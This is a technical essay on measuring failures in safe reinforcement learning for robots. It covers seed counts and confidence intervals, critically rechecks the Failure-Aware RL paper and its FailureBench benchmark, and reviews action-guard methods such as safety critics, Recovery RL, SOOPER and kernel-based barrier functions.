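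The bootstrap doesn't work when no seed has a failure, because every resample averages zero and the interval has no width. The team can then apply the exact bound to seeds instead of episodes. If ten independent seeds finish without a failure, the chance that a new training run will contain at least one could still be as high as 26%. With three clean seeds, it could be 63%. *Temporal-Causal Inference for Reinforcement Learning via Automata Learning* (2026) takes this approach in a similar case. It bootstraps average scores over 50 seeds, but when no seed reaches a certain stage of the task, it gives an interval of 0 to 7.1% for the probability that a new seed would.

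Each phase of training needs its own calculation, with phase boundaries defined by step count before training begins. *Probe with Participation Trophies* averages each seed's results within each phase before comparing seeds, so a seed tested many times counts no more than any other.

Two methods can also share seeds. If seed 7 gives both methods the same starting positions and random disturbances, the team can subtract one result from the other for each seed and analyse the ten differences. *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?* (2025) studies this design in an economic simulation. Pairing helps when a seed that is hard for one method tends to be hard for the other. If the two methods' results have equal variance and a correlation of 0.5, pairing halves the variance of the difference. The correlation may be weaker in robot learning, because the methods see different situations as soon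 as their actions differ, so it is worth computing the correlation before relying on pairing.

### How many seeds are enough

To measure how the number of seeds affects uncertainty, Tomilin and colleagues trained each of eight algorithms with 20 seeds on the easiest level of all eight CRAX tasks and computed 95% confidence intervals for the final scores. On average, the interval was about ±90% of the mean with two seeds, ±40% with three and ±22% with five, and it narrowed only slowly after that. At ±22%, an average cost of 100 has an interval from 78 to 122, so a rival method with a cost of 90 has not clearly done better.

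These averages cover both return and cost, but the results vary widely between tasks. With ten seeds, the half-width was about 5% on two navigation tasks but about 30% on block pushing and two walking tasks. On the hardest tasks, it stayed near 30% even with 20 seeds because the agent occasionally failed to learn anything useful.

On block pushing and on Reacher Reach, a task with a simulated two-jointed arm, the interval was narrower with three seeds than with 20 because the first three runs happened to agree. A reader who sees only the three-seed interval can't tell that this has happened. CRAX's own tables may contain an example, since P3O's return on Reacher Reach is 31.4 in a tuning experiment with three seeds and 98.6 in the main results with ten, for the same listed settings and number of steps. Chance may not fully explain the difference, because all five methods in the tuning experiment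 scored lower there than in the main results.

Rare disasters are the hardest outcomes to detect with only a few seeds. Patterson and colleagues trained DQN, a standard algorithm, on a small task called PuddleWorld, where about 5% of runs turned out very badly. A sample of ten runs includes none of these about 60% of the time, and then the average is too good and the interval is too narrow. In this case, about 20 runs were enough for accurate bootstrap intervals, and 30 for an accurate average.

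The standard advice on working with few runs comes from Agarwal and colleagues. In 2021, papers commonly used three to ten runs per task. For their Atari case study, Agarwal and colleagues ran five algorithms 100 times each and found that a reliable median score across games required 50 to 100 runs. Since few groups could do that many runs, they recommended reporting intervals instead of single numbers, plotting the distribution of scores over all runs, and publishing every run. They also recommended the *interquartile mean*, which drops the best and worst quarters of the results and averages the rest.

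The interquartile mean suits returns from many games, where a few extreme scores can dominate the average, but it is a poor choice for failures. If eight seeds have 2, 2, 3, 3, 4, 4, 5 and 60 failures, their interquartile mean is 3.5 and their ordinary mean is 10.4. The interquartile mean leaves out the seed with 60 failures, which a laboratory most needs to know about. Patterson and colleagues object on similar grounds, citing DQN agents that learned to jump off a simulated cliff at the start of every episode. For failures, it is better to report the ordinary mean and the worst seed.

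Agarwal and colleagues also found that bootstrap intervals are too narrow with three runs. The 95% interval then extends only from the lowest result to the highest, so it misses the true average whenever all three results fall on the same side of it. If each result is equally likely to fall above or below the true average, this happens 25% of the time instead of the intended 5%.

Recent work has kept this approach and made the role of the seed more explicit. *How Much, Then Where* (2026), which compares training methods for language-model agents, resamples seeds first and then test items within each seed. It had three seeds and acknowledges that its intervals are only approximate. *What Broke & Why* (2026) asks how many seeds a claimed improvement requires. The standard formula for the number of seeds per method is

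$$n=\frac{2\,(z_{1-\alpha/2}+z_{1-\beta})^2\,\sigma^2}{\Delta^2},$$

where $\Delta$ is the difference to detect and $\sigma$ the standard deviation between seeds. The $z$ terms depend on the accepted risks of a false alarm, $\alpha$, and of a missed difference, $\beta$. At 5% and 20%, the formula becomes roughly $15.7\,\sigma^2/\Delta^2$. In that project, scores varied by about 5 percentage points between seeds, so detecting a gain of 5 points took 16 seeds per method, 3 points took 44, and 2 points took 99. For the glass-pushing arm, if the failure rate varies by 3 points between seeds, showing that a method cuts it from 5% to 2.5% takes about 23 seeds per method.

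Comparing many measures also raises the risk of a false positive. Four safety measures in three phases on eight tasks make 96 comparisons, and if the two methods were identical, about five would look significant at the 5% level. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends a statistical correction in such cases. A simpler precaution is to name one main safety measure before training.

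In a simulator, 10 seeds per method seems a reasonable minimum for a claim about failures, with 20 or more if a rare bad run would matter. Few teams can train a real arm that often. With two or three runs, they can still show that a method works on their robot and report each result, but they have little basis for saying how much safer it is than another method.

### A table to copy

| Item | What to report for each method |
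|---|---|
| Starting policy | Which pretrained policy, with its return and failure rate when frozen |
| Failure definition | The written rule, the date the team fixed it, and who or what applied it |
| Training budget | Steps, episodes, time limit per episode, and hours including repairs |
| Data reuse | Average number of times training uses each step |
| Tuning | Settings tried, runs per setting, and failures during tuning |
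| Training failures | Count, rate per episode and cost rate, for each third of training |
| Return | Final return and return earned during training |
| Final test | Failures and episodes with the policy frozen, with an exact upper bound |
| Seeds | Number of seeds, interval over seeds, and the worst seed |
| Records | Full curves and logs for every run, including runs that stopped early |

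## Checking a published result: Failure-Aware RL and FailureBench

*Failure-Aware RL* (Li and colleagues, January 2026) reports both failure episodes and average return, so it is a good paper for trying the checks described so far. According to the abstract, its method, FARL, cut failures requiring human intervention by 73.1% during training on a real robot arm and raised performance by 11.3%. The experiments give good reason to think that FARL prevents many failures. The 11.3% is much weaker evidence of better performance, because the same calculation gives a higher figure for the method FARL is meant to beat.

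### Four tasks, each with one kind of failure

FailureBench, the paper's simulated benchmark, consists of four modified tasks from Meta-World, a widely used collection of tasks for the Sawyer robot arm.

| Task | Goal | Failure |
|---|---|---|
| Bounded Push | Push a puck to a target | The puck leaves the workspace |
| Bounded Soccer | Hit a ball into a goal | The ball crosses the boundary |
| Fragile Push Wall | Push a fragile object to a target behind a wall | The object hits the wall |
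| Obstructed Push | Push an object to a target, past a fragile vase | Anything hits the vase |

These rules are narrow. An arm that crushes the fragile object while pushing it has not failed unless the object also touches the wall.

Li and colleagues count failure episodes during a million steps of online fine-tuning, so the count includes failures that occur while the policy is exploring. They measure average return at the end of fine-tuning.

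### A guard that looks a few steps ahead

FARL needs three trained components before fine-tuning starts. The *task policy*, which performs the task, first imitates 20 medium-quality demonstrations and then improves offline. The *recovery policy* learns from 120 scripted demonstrations of an arm backing out of situations that were about to go wrong. The *world model*, a network that predicts the outcomes of actions, learns from the task demonstrations and a large set of recorded failures.

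During fine-tuning, the task policy proposes an action and the world model plays it forward. The model compresses the arm's observation into a short list of numbers, predicts how the list will change, and estimates how likely the step is to be a failure. It then reconstructs an observation from the predicted numbers, so that the task policy can choose its next imagined action. After $H$ further steps, the guard adds up the estimates:

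$$C_H=\sum_{i=t}^{t+H}\gamma_{\text{risk}}^{\,i-t}\,\hat c_i .$$

Here $\hat c_i$ is the predicted chance of failure at step $i$, and $\gamma_{\text{risk}}$ is a number below 1 that gives later steps less weight. Suppose that $H=3$, $\gamma_{\text{risk}}=0.9$, and the four predictions are 0, 0, 0.1 and 0.4. The total is $0.081+0.292$, or about 0.37. If the threshold $\varepsilon_{\text{safe}}$ is 0.3, the guard discards the proposed action and the arm carries out the recovery policy's action instead. (These values are invented. The paper gives neither $H$ nor the threshold, and anyone repeating the experiment would need both.)

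The task policy learns from whichever action the arm carried out. It is trained with PPO, whose update assumes that the policy being trained chose the action. This assumption is false whenever the guard intervenes, and the paper does not discuss how much the mismatch matters.

Li and colleagues freeze the world model and the recovery policy during fine-tuning because they had little failure data and observed that keeping the recovery policy fixed made exploration safer. But the recovery policy learned from failures of the pretrained policy with noise added, so it may work less well if the task policy later starts to fail in other ways. Separate failure counts for early and late training would show whether this happened, but the paper gives only totals.

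### Fewer failures in simulation

The main comparison is with Uni-O4, the offline-to-online algorithm that FARL builds on, run without a guard. FARL had 43.6% fewer failure episodes on average over the four tasks, and 65.8% fewer at best. Its return after fine-tuning was similar or higher, so it did not avoid failures by doing the task less well.

Uni-O4 had neither the recovery demonstrations nor the recorded failures. The 43.6% therefore measures the combined effect of the guard and the extra data. This is still the relevant comparison for a laboratory deciding whether to use the guard, because the guard requires that data.

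Li and colleagues also replaced one part of FARL at a time, which is more informative about why it works. One variant replaces the world model with the *safety critic* from *Recovery RL*, a single network that estimates the chance of failure over the rest of the episode without simulating the steps in between. The other replaces the recovery policy with MPPI, a planner that samples many sequences of actions, discards those that the world model rates as too risky, and picks the one with the best predicted return from the rest. The table gives the number of failure episodes in a million steps.

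| Task | FARL | With Recovery RL's critic | With MPPI planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bounded Push | 951 ± 52 | 1,251 ± 293 | 1,112 ± 180 |
| Bounded Soccer | 879 ± 121 | 1,687 ± 131 | 2,023 ± 280 |
| Fragile Push Wall | 3,393 ± 43 | 4,234 ± 57 | 3,753 ± 13 |
| Obstructed Push | 1,915 ± 711 | 2,175 ± 128 | 2,229 ± 727 |

FARL has the lowest average in every row. Judging whether a difference would appear again if the experiment were repeated requires the ± figures, which the paper does not define for this table. They are probably standard deviations over three training runs, since the text uses the term "standard deviation" for the real-robot results and another table is stated to average three seeds. Also, all the averages here are whole numbers or end in .67 before rounding, as averages of three whole-number counts can.

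On that reading, the advantage over Recovery RL's critic is clear on Bounded Soccer, where the difference is 808 failure episodes (95% interval about 520 to 1,090). It is also clear on Fragile Push Wall, but not on Obstructed Push. On Bounded Push the difference is 300, but the interval runs from about −400 to 1,000, so three runs cannot establish which critic is better. If the ± figures are standard errors instead, the advantage is still clear on Bounded Soccer and Fragile Push Wall.

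Replacing FARL's recovery policy with a planner led to 130% more failures on Bounded Soccer, while replacing its critic led to 92% more. Li and colleagues suggest that the recovery demonstrations contain manoeuvres a planner would struggle to discover. This fits the task, because a rolling ball leaves little time to search for a recovery. On Fragile Push Wall the critic mattered more, since replacing it added 25% to failures and replacing the recovery policy added 11%.

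### What 3,393 failures imply about the episodes

FARL's count of 3,393 failure episodes on Fragile Push Wall also limits how long its average episode can have been. If every episode in the million steps failed, the average length would be just under 295 steps. Any successful episodes would lower that average.

This is shorter than expected. EnvPool's *MetaWorld*, the documentation for a fast reimplementation of the tasks, gives a limit of 500 steps per episode in version 3 of the benchmark. A million steps would hold only 2,000 episodes of that length, so FailureBench must use a shorter limit or end some episodes early, presumably when a failure occurs. The paper does not specify which. Its abstract directs readers to the project page for code, but no public repository appears to be available to check.

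The returns give a hint, but it depends on the version of Meta-World. *Meta-World+* (McLean, Chatzaroulas and colleagues, 2025) explains that the benchmark has had two sets of reward functions and that undocumented changes led researchers to compare results across them. On a set of ten tasks, one algorithm, PaCo, succeeded in 26.2% of attempts with the older rewards and 73.6% with the newer ones.

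With the newer rewards, a step earns at most 10 points, so FARL's return of 4,594 on Bounded Push would need at least 460 steps. That suggests that episodes have a limit of about 500 steps and that failures end them early. With the older rewards, a single step of one pick-and-place task could earn about 1,200 points, so the return would imply almost nothing about episode length. *Failure-Aware RL* does not say which version of the rewards it uses. Some of its other returns are negative, which the newer rewards cannot produce on their own. Li and colleagues may have subtracted a penalty for failures or used the older rewards. The figures may also be changes in return, because the paper defines its return measure as an "improvement", although the table's caption calls them average returns.

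If episodes are limited to 500 steps and only a failure ends one early, the run can include at most 2,000 clean episodes alongside the 3,393 failures. FARL's arm therefore hit the wall in at least 63% of its training episodes on this task. If every episode instead lasted exactly 200 steps, the failure rate would be 68%. For the rate to be as low as 10%, the average episode would have to last about 29 steps, which could happen only if success also ended episodes, and very quickly.

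Early endings would also exaggerate the difference in counts between methods. If failed episodes last 100 steps and the others 500, the counts in the ablation table correspond to these rates:

| Fragile Push Wall | Failure episodes | All episodes | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| FARL | 3,393 | 4,714 | 72% |
| With Recovery RL's critic | 4,234 | 5,387 | 79% |

The critic's failure count is 25% higher, but its failure rate is only 9% higher. The methods rank in the same order on both measures. Reporting the total number of episodes for each run would have settled the question.

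The paper's real robot makes about five decisions per second, so a million steps would take about 56 hours, and 3,393 failures would mean a broken object roughly every minute. FARL reduces failures on this task, but no laboratory could run it for a million steps with objects that really break.

### Safe-learning methods without failure counts

Li and colleagues also fine-tuned the same pretrained policy with PPO-Lagrangian, P3O and CPO, three established safe-learning methods. The results are average returns over three seeds.

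| Method | Bounded Push | Bounded Soccer | Fragile Push Wall | Obstructed Push |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FARL | 4,594 | 2,277 | 3,220 | 1,227 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 421 | 405 | 269 | 544 |
| P3O | 95 | 599 | −279 | 456 |
| CPO | 156 | 693 | −995 | 47 |

FARL's returns are far higher, but the table has no failure counts. The workshop version by Li and colleagues also omits them from the table, and their project page compares failures only for FARL and Uni-O4. The missing counts matter because the three methods compared with FARL in the table are designed to limit failures. If PPO-Lagrangian had only 100 failures on Bounded Push, a laboratory with expensive equipment might still consider it despite its low return. If it had 3,000, it would be worse than FARL on both failures and return.

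The paper summarises the table by saying that FARL outperforms these methods by over 800% on average, but it does not explain the calculation. A percentage increase over a negative return has no useful meaning, so simple averages over the four tasks are safer. FARL averages 2,829, and PPO-Lagrangian, the best of the three rivals, averages 410.

Li and colleagues suspect that standard safe-learning algorithms are fundamentally incompatible with pretrained policies, because the algorithms' objectives pull the policy away from what it learned offline. They may be right, but three seeds and four tasks cannot show that the incompatibility is fundamental. PPO-Lagrangian's return on Bounded Push has a ± value of 841, twice the average return. If this is a standard deviation over three seeds, the runs could have scored about −65, −65 and 1,390. A gap that large between runs may indicate a tuning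 problem. Li and colleagues report careful tuning but do not list the settings they tried.

### The 11.3% on the real arm

Li and colleagues trained on the real Franka arm for 50 episodes on each of three tasks. In Fragile Push Wall, the object is only assumed to be fragile, so a collision did no harm. In Disturbed Push, the obstacle is a decorative flower that a person moves at random. In Bounded Soccer, the arm kicks a ball across uneven turf, so even a straight kick can go off course.

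The paper prints the average return before and after fine-tuning. The last column below adds the percentage gain.

| Task | Method | Before | After | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fragile Push Wall | Uni-O4 | 343.28 | 369.15 | 7.5% |
| | FARL | 349.95 | 363.65 | 3.9% |
| Disturbed Push | Uni-O4 | 262.62 | 308.29 | 17.4% |
| | FARL | 321.49 | 384.52 | 19.6% |
| Bounded Soccer | Uni-O4 | 512.79 | 615.97 | 20.1% |
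| | FARL | 578.77 | 638.96 | 10.4% |

FARL's three gains average 11.3%, which matches the figure in the abstract. That figure is therefore FARL's improvement over its own starting point, though a reader could easily mistake it for an advantage over Uni-O4. Uni-O4's gains, calculated the same way, average 15.0%.

FARL ended with the higher return on two of the three tasks, and its final return was about 9% higher on average, so it would be wrong to conclude that the guard slowed learning by a quarter. But FARL also began about 12% higher, which is odd because the project page by Li and colleagues says both methods start from the same pretrained policy with the same level of exploration noise.

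Chance could explain the different starting scores, since the ± on each is between 121 and 150. If so, the fairest starting point for both methods is the average of their two scores on each task. From that starting point, FARL gained about 18% and Uni-O4 about 8%, which reverses the ranking. The guard could also explain the difference if it was already active when the team tested FARL's starting policy. The final scores would then probably include the guard too, and removing it after training would eliminate part of FARL's lead. The paper does not say whether the guard was on during tests.

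Final returns are the most reliable comparison, but they differ by only −1.5% and 3.7% on two of the three tasks. The third, Disturbed Push, accounts for most of the 9%, with 384.52 against 308.29 and a ± of at least 80 on each. The paper does not report how many training runs or test episodes produced these figures. The results are consistent with a guard that does not reduce return on these tasks, but they do not establish whether it raises return.

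### Failures or failing steps

The 73.1% has a different problem, which is that its unit is unclear. The paper counts failure episodes in simulation, but the caption of its real-robot chart refers to "total failure state-action pairs", where each pair is one step of the log. The project page from Li and colleagues labels the same comparison as the total number of failures.

The units give the same count if an operator stops each episode at its first failing step, but they can differ widely if the episode continues. Suppose the ball gets out in 10 of 50 episodes both with and without a guard. Without the guard, it stays out for ten steps each time, making 100 pairs. With the guard, the arm happens to lose the ball closer to the end of the episode, and the total is 27 pairs. The chart would show 73% fewer failures although the same number of episodes failed.

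The more natural reading is that a failure ends the episode early, because the paper defines these failures as events that a person has to put right. In that case, the 73.1% is a large reduction in failure episodes. Stating when an episode ends would remove the doubt. A count of failure episodes for each task would also help readers judge how much luck could have contributed in runs of only 50 episodes.

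### The failures that trained the guard

The world model needs training on failures before it can predict them, so someone has to produce those failures. For the simulated tasks, Li and colleagues ran the pretrained policy with added noise and kept the attempts that went wrong. This is a sensible way to collect examples that resemble the failures of online fine-tuning. It yielded 20,000 to 200,000 "transition sequences containing failures", none of which are included in the failure counts.

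The number of failures is unclear from the wording. If the count is of single steps and a failed attempt lasts 100 steps, the team caused between 200 and 2,000 failures per task. FARL had 951 failure episodes on Bounded Push. If its reduction there was the average of 43.6%, Uni-O4 had about 1,686, and the guard prevented about 735. Preparing the guard would then have caused between a quarter and nearly three times as many failures as the guard prevented. If each of the 20,000 or more sequences contains a separate failure, preparation caused far more failures than fine-tuning did.

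On the real arm, an operator steered the robot into failures by remote control. The team collected 40–80 trajectories for the three kinds of demonstration, but it is unclear from the paper whether this is the total or the number for each kind. There were about 13 to 27 staged failures per task if it is a total divided equally, or 40 to 80 if it is the number for each kind. For comparison, a training run of 50 episodes can have at most 50 failure episodes.

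Staged failures usually do less damage than accidents, because the operator can choose a slow speed and use a plastic cup instead of a glass. The guard can also be reused for several training runs. Li and colleagues helpfully report the human effort, which was 30–60 minutes of remote control per task.

### A theorem that assumes there is no trade-off

Li and colleagues offer a theorem to explain how a guard can improve both safety and return. It relies on the *advantage* of an action, $A(s,a)$, which is the return expected from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and then following the task policy, minus the return expected from following the task policy from $s$ onward. If an action has an advantage of 3, its expected return is 3 points higher than the average for the policy's choices in that state.

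An action is risky if its predicted failure score $C_H$ is above the threshold, and $p_{\text{risk}}(s)$ is the chance that the task policy picks a risky action in state $s$. The theorem makes three assumptions. The task policy sometimes picks risky actions. The recovery policy picks a safe one with probability at least $1-\epsilon_{\text{rec}}$. And safe actions have a higher average advantage than risky ones, by at least $\delta>0$. The conclusion is

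$$\Delta J_{\text{FARL}}\ \ge\ \Delta J_{\text{baseline}}+\mathbb{E}_s[p_{\text{risk}}(s)]\,\delta\,(1-\epsilon_{\text{rec}})-O(\epsilon_{\text{rec}}),$$

where $\Delta J$ stands for the improvement in expected return. The last term is a loss of unspecified size from the cases in which recovery fails.

The proof relies on FARL replacing each risky action with a recovery action and leaving safe actions unchanged. In each state, the average advantage changes by $p_{\text{risk}}(s)$ times the difference in advantage between the recovery action and the risky one. By the third assumption, that difference is at least $\delta$ whenever recovery works. If the policy proposes a risky action 10% of the time, $\delta$ is 5 points and recovery succeeds 95% of the time, the gain is at least $0.1\times5\times0.95$, or about 0.48 points per decision, before subtracting the last term.

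The third assumption contains nearly all of the conclusion. Safe exploration is difficult because a risky action can also earn more. Suppose a fast push close to the wall earns 2 points more than the recovery policy's detour, even after allowing for collisions. If the task policy proposes such a push in 10% of its decisions, the guard loses an average of 0.2 points per decision. The theorem excludes this case by assumption, so it shows only that safety would not reduce return when its assumptions hold.

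Those circumstances may well hold in FailureBench. A puck outside the workspace can no longer reach the target, and if a failure ends the episode, the arm also loses the reward it could still have earned. They do not hold when breaking the limit raises the return. In CRAX's humanoid task with a speed limit, ordinary PPO earned more than twice the return of the best method that finished within the budget.

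With exact values, the term $\Delta J_{\text{baseline}}$ is always zero, because the proof defines it as the average advantage of the task policy's own actions, and advantage measures an action against that policy's average. The theorem therefore compares the actions that the arm carries out with and without a guard at one moment in training. It doesn't cover what PPO then learns from those actions, although the paper uses the theorem to explain better performance after fine-tuning.

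The original version also has a gap. It assumes that safe actions are better than risky ones on average, but the proof requires this to hold for the particular safe actions that the recovery policy chooses. A recovery policy that always freezes the arm could satisfy the assumption and still ruin the return. In the workshop paper, Li and colleagues compare safe actions from the recovery policy with risky actions from the task policy, which closes the gap but brings the assumption even closer to the conclusion.

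Researchers could test the assumption in FailureBench. They would restore copies of the simulator to moments when the guard intervened, run the rejected action in half of them and the recovery action in the other half, and compare the returns. The same experiment would show how often the guard blocked a harmless action, which the paper does not report.

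## Limiting which actions the agent may try

FARL's guard is one of a family of methods that check each action before the agent carries it out. The methods differ in what they learn before fine-tuning, how they check an action, what they do when it fails the check, and which record of that step they train on. These choices affect learning as well as safety, because the agent never sees the result of an action that a guard always blocks.

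### Safety critics

Srinivasan, Eysenbach and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to be Safe*, trained the kind of safety critic that Recovery RL also uses. It learns to estimate the chance of a later failure from a recursive formula:

$$Q_{\text{risk}}(s_t,a_t)=c_t+(1-c_t)\,\gamma_{\text{risk}}\,\mathbb{E}\big[Q_{\text{risk}}(s_{t+1},a_{t+1})\big].$$

Here $c_t$ is 1 if the state $s_t$ is a failure and 0 otherwise, so a failure scores 1. In any other state, an action scores $\gamma_{\text{risk}}$ times the expected score of the next step. Training therefore raises the scores of the pushes that led to the broken glass, working back one step at a time from the break.

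If $\gamma_{\text{risk}}$ is 1, the score is the probability of a failure at any later point in the episode. With $\gamma_{\text{risk}}=0.8$, a push that is certain to break the glass five steps later scores $0.8^5$, or 0.33, and one that is certain to break it six steps later scores 0.26. A threshold of 0.3 would block the first push and allow the second, although both will break the glass. The threshold equals the failure probability that the team accepts only when $\gamma_{\text{risk}}$ is 1, so a report should give $\gamma_{\text{risk}}$ alongside the threshold.

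SQRL trains its critic on an easier version of the task, in a setting where failures do little harm. During fine-tuning, it draws several actions from the policy, discards those whose estimated risk is above the threshold and chooses among the rest. If all of them are above the threshold, the robot takes the least risky one. In the experiments, such actions usually steadied the robot but limited the return it could get in the rest of the episode. The policy trains on the action the robot carried out, and an extra term in its objective discourages it from proposing risky actions. The critic stays fixed during fine-tuning.

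The critic's training data should come mainly from recent policies with the check switched on. Early in training, the policy often follows a safe push with a dangerous one, so a critic trained on those episodes would rate safe pushes as dangerous too. With data from checked policies, a low score means that an action is safe if the check stays on afterwards.

In simulation, SQRL failed in about 1% of cases on a navigation task with lava pits. With SQRL, a four-legged robot pretrained to run at 0.3 metres per second and fine-tuned to run at 0.4 fell about 5% of the time. With ordinary soft actor-critic, it fell about three times as often. The guard also sped up the robot's learning, probably because falls end episodes early. On a third task, rotating a cube with a robot hand, SQRL dropped the cube least often, but ordinary soft actor-critic performed better. Srinivasan and colleagues describe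 their guard as overly cautious on that task. All these figures exclude failures during pretraining.

### Recovery RL

A safety critic can reject an action, but the policy may be unable to propose a safe alternative. *Recovery RL* (Thananjeyan, Balakrishna et al., 2020) therefore trains a second policy only to lower the predicted risk. Like FARL's recovery policy, it takes over when the risk score of the proposed action exceeds a threshold.

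The critic and the recovery policy first learn from examples of failures. The team collected these by steering simulated agents towards the nearest obstacle, or by guiding an arm towards a stack of blocks and adding noise when it got close. Both networks keep learning during online training.

Recovery RL trains the task policy on altered records, which pair the action the policy proposed with the result of the action the robot carried out. If the task policy proposes a hard push and the recovery policy pulls the gripper back instead, the record pairs the hard push with the result of pulling back. This correctly describes what happens when the task policy proposes a hard push while the recovery policy is active, although the push did not physically cause the result. If the record listed "pull back" as the action, the task policy would learn nothing about its own proposal and might keep making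 it. The critic and the recovery policy train on the action the robot carried out. Without the altered records, the method rarely completed its simulated task of lifting one block without toppling the others.

On that task, skipping the pretraining also hurt results far more than freezing the critic and recovery policy once online training began. The team supplied 20,000 recorded steps, but 1,000 were enough for good performance, and results were much worse with fewer.

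The main results are ratios of task successes to violations. Recovery RL's ratio was 2 to 20 times that of the next best method in six simulated tasks, and three times as high on a physical surgical robot that had to avoid plastic obstacles. On the block task, Recovery RL had the most successes and the fewest violations when its recovery policy planned ahead using a learned model. Recovery RL's success rate matched or exceeded the next best method's on every simulated task except one with a moving obstacle.

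The comparison may favour Recovery RL somewhat. Thananjeyan and colleagues tuned the critic's $\gamma_{\text{risk}}$ and threshold for their own method and used the same values for the other methods, although they tuned those methods' penalties separately. Their reward curves also omit episodes with violations, so the curves don't show how much those violations reduced return.

In most tasks, the recovery policy was already in control when a violation occurred, so the critic had detected the danger but the rescue failed. Thananjeyan and colleagues suggest that such a system could call a person instead. Recording whether the guard had stepped in before each failure is useful because missed warnings require a better critic, while failed rescues require an earlier warning or a better recovery policy.

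### SOOPER and its cautious fallback

SOOPER's fallback is a policy that can already do the task, slowly and cautiously, whereas the recovery policy in Recovery RL can only get the robot out of danger. Wendl, As and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, call this fallback the *prior policy* and train it in a simulator or on recorded data.

SOOPER also learns a model of the environment, consisting of several neural networks. Where they disagree about what will happen next, the method treats the prediction as uncertain. Before each action it checks whether

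$$\sum_{\tau<t}\gamma^{\tau}c_\tau+\gamma^{t}\,\hat Q_c(s_t,a_t)<d .$$

The sum is the cost so far in the episode, and $d$ is the cost budget. $\hat Q_c$ is the predicted cost of taking the action and then following the prior policy, plus a penalty of $\lambda$ times the model's uncertainty along the way. If the total reaches the budget, the prior policy chooses the action instead.

For example, suppose the budget is 5, the arm has already incurred a cost of 2, the model predicts 2 more, and the uncertainty is 0.5. Ignoring the discount $\gamma$, the total is 4.5 with $\lambda=1$, so the arm may go ahead. With $\lambda=3$ the total is 5.5, so the prior policy takes over. The arm can enter situations that the prior policy would avoid, if the prior policy could still finish the episode within the budget.

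The real transitions improve the model, and the new policy then trains on episodes simulated with that model. A simulated episode ends wherever the guard would intervene, and the policy receives a cautious estimate of what the prior policy would have earned from there. If that estimate is 20 and the new policy could safely earn 35 by continuing, triggering the guard lowers its return by 15. Wendl and colleagues tested the method on a simulated race car and a cart that swings a pole upright. Costs stayed high on both tasks when they removed the early endings. With the early endings in place, the new policy relied on the prior policy less often as training went on.

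Across five simulated tasks, SOOPER stayed within the cost limit throughout training. Its final return was similar to or higher than that of every other method that stayed within the limit. These scores are for the policy with its guard on.

The team varied $\lambda$ on the pole task. Higher values, which made the agent more cautious, kept the cost within the limit more consistently and reduced return only slightly, at least on this task.

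SOOPER also gives the new policy a bonus for visiting situations where the model's predictions are uncertain. Wendl and colleagues compared different bonus sizes by measuring *regret*, the return lost during learning compared with the best policy that satisfies the limit. Average regret was lowest at an intermediate bonus. With too small a bonus, the agent did not discover enough new safe behaviour, and with too large a bonus, it explored for too many episodes. The harm from too large a bonus shrank as training continued, so it matters most in a short run, such as one on a real robot.

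In the hardware test, a remote-controlled car had to reach a goal behind three tyres, with a controller running 60 times per second. Over five seeds, SOOPER roughly doubled the reward of a prior policy trained in a simulator and stayed within the cost limit throughout. It also improved on a prior policy trained on about ten minutes of real driving data. The cost of hitting a tyre depends on the car's kinetic energy, so a run within the limit may still include gentle collisions.

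Another experiment suggests that a useful fallback speeds up learning. The team halved the size of the goal in a navigation task and compared SOOPER with SAILR, an earlier method. Both started from the same pretrained policy, and SAILR used a fallback that only brakes. SAILR stayed within the limit but learned more slowly than SOOPER. The two methods differ in other ways, so the fallback may not explain the whole gap.

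SOOPER guarantees safety only if the prior policy already satisfies the limit and the model's uncertainty estimates are reliable. A policy that makes the arm break 2 glasses in every 100 attempts cannot serve as the prior if the limit is 1 in 100.

### Kernel-based safe exploration

Majumdar, Singh and Soudjani (2026), in *Kernel-Based Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, start without a safe policy or a set of recorded failures. After a short period of random action, their method, KBSE, learns a *barrier function* during training. This function, $B$, gives every state a number that is never negative. It has to be at most $\eta$ at the start and at least $\nu$ in every unsafe state, and its expected increase per step must not exceed $c$. Over $T$ steps, these conditions imply

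$$P(\text{reaching an unsafe state})\le\frac{\eta+cT}{\nu}.$$

The average value of $B$ can rise to at most $\eta+cT$, and when the average is low, $B$ can rarely be as high as $\nu$. With $\eta=0.1$, $\nu=1$ and $c=0.001$, the bound is 0.3 for an episode of 200 steps. For 800 steps it is 0.9, which gives almost no protection.

KBSE builds $B$ from a *kernel*, a formula for how similar two states are. The value of $B$ in a new state is a weighted sum of that state's similarities to recorded states, with weights fitted to the recorded states' safe and unsafe labels. A related calculation estimates how much $B$ will rise after an action. KBSE repeats the fitting as data accumulate, every 10,000 steps on most tasks.

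To correct an action, KBSE fits a simple linear model to the last 500 transitions and searches for the closest action that keeps the predicted value of $B$ at or below $\nu$. It stores the corrected action for training. The algorithm as printed corrects an action only when the current state is already unsafe, although Majumdar and colleagues describe the method as keeping exploration safe. If the code does the same, KBSE helps a robot leave the unsafe region but does nothing to stop it from entering.

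The table gives KBSE's training record on seven simulated tasks. The shares are calculated assuming that each violation is one unsafe step. The last column compares KBSE's training time with that of the slowest of four other methods.

| Task | Violations | Share of training steps | 90% had occurred by | Extra training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 4,211 | 8.4% | 82% of training | 16% |
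| Mountain car | 342 | 0.7% | 82% | 0% |
| Inverted pendulum | 24 | 0.01% | 7% | 6% |
| Hopper | 5,250 | 0.9% | 69% | 15% |
| Walker | 7,289 | 1.2% | 27% | 33% |
| Ant | 105,113 | 17.5% | 53% | 128% |
| Humanoid | 923 | 0.09% | 21% | 71% |

Majumdar and colleagues conclude that violations fall significantly in the later stages of training. On the pendulum, 90% of violations had happened by 82% of training, which is only a modest improvement on the 90% expected if violations occurred at a constant rate. The pendulum's violation rate after that point was still about half the average for the whole run. The walker's violations were much more concentrated at the start. The ant, a four-legged robot that must keep its body above a certain height, was still unsafe on about 3.7% of steps after 90% of its violations had happened.

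The paper attributes the extra training time to the number of violations, since each one requires a correction. This explanation fits the ant but not the humanoid, which had few violations and still took 71% longer to train. The humanoid's state has 376 numbers, which may slow other parts of the method.

Majumdar and colleagues give no training violation counts for the rival methods. They consider the measure inapplicable because those methods do not allow for a chosen probability of violation. But anyone can count unsafe steps under any algorithm, and without those counts readers cannot tell whether KBSE made training safer. KBSE's count for the hopper also differs within the paper. It is 5,250 in the main results and 3,745 in another experiment with the same safety rule.

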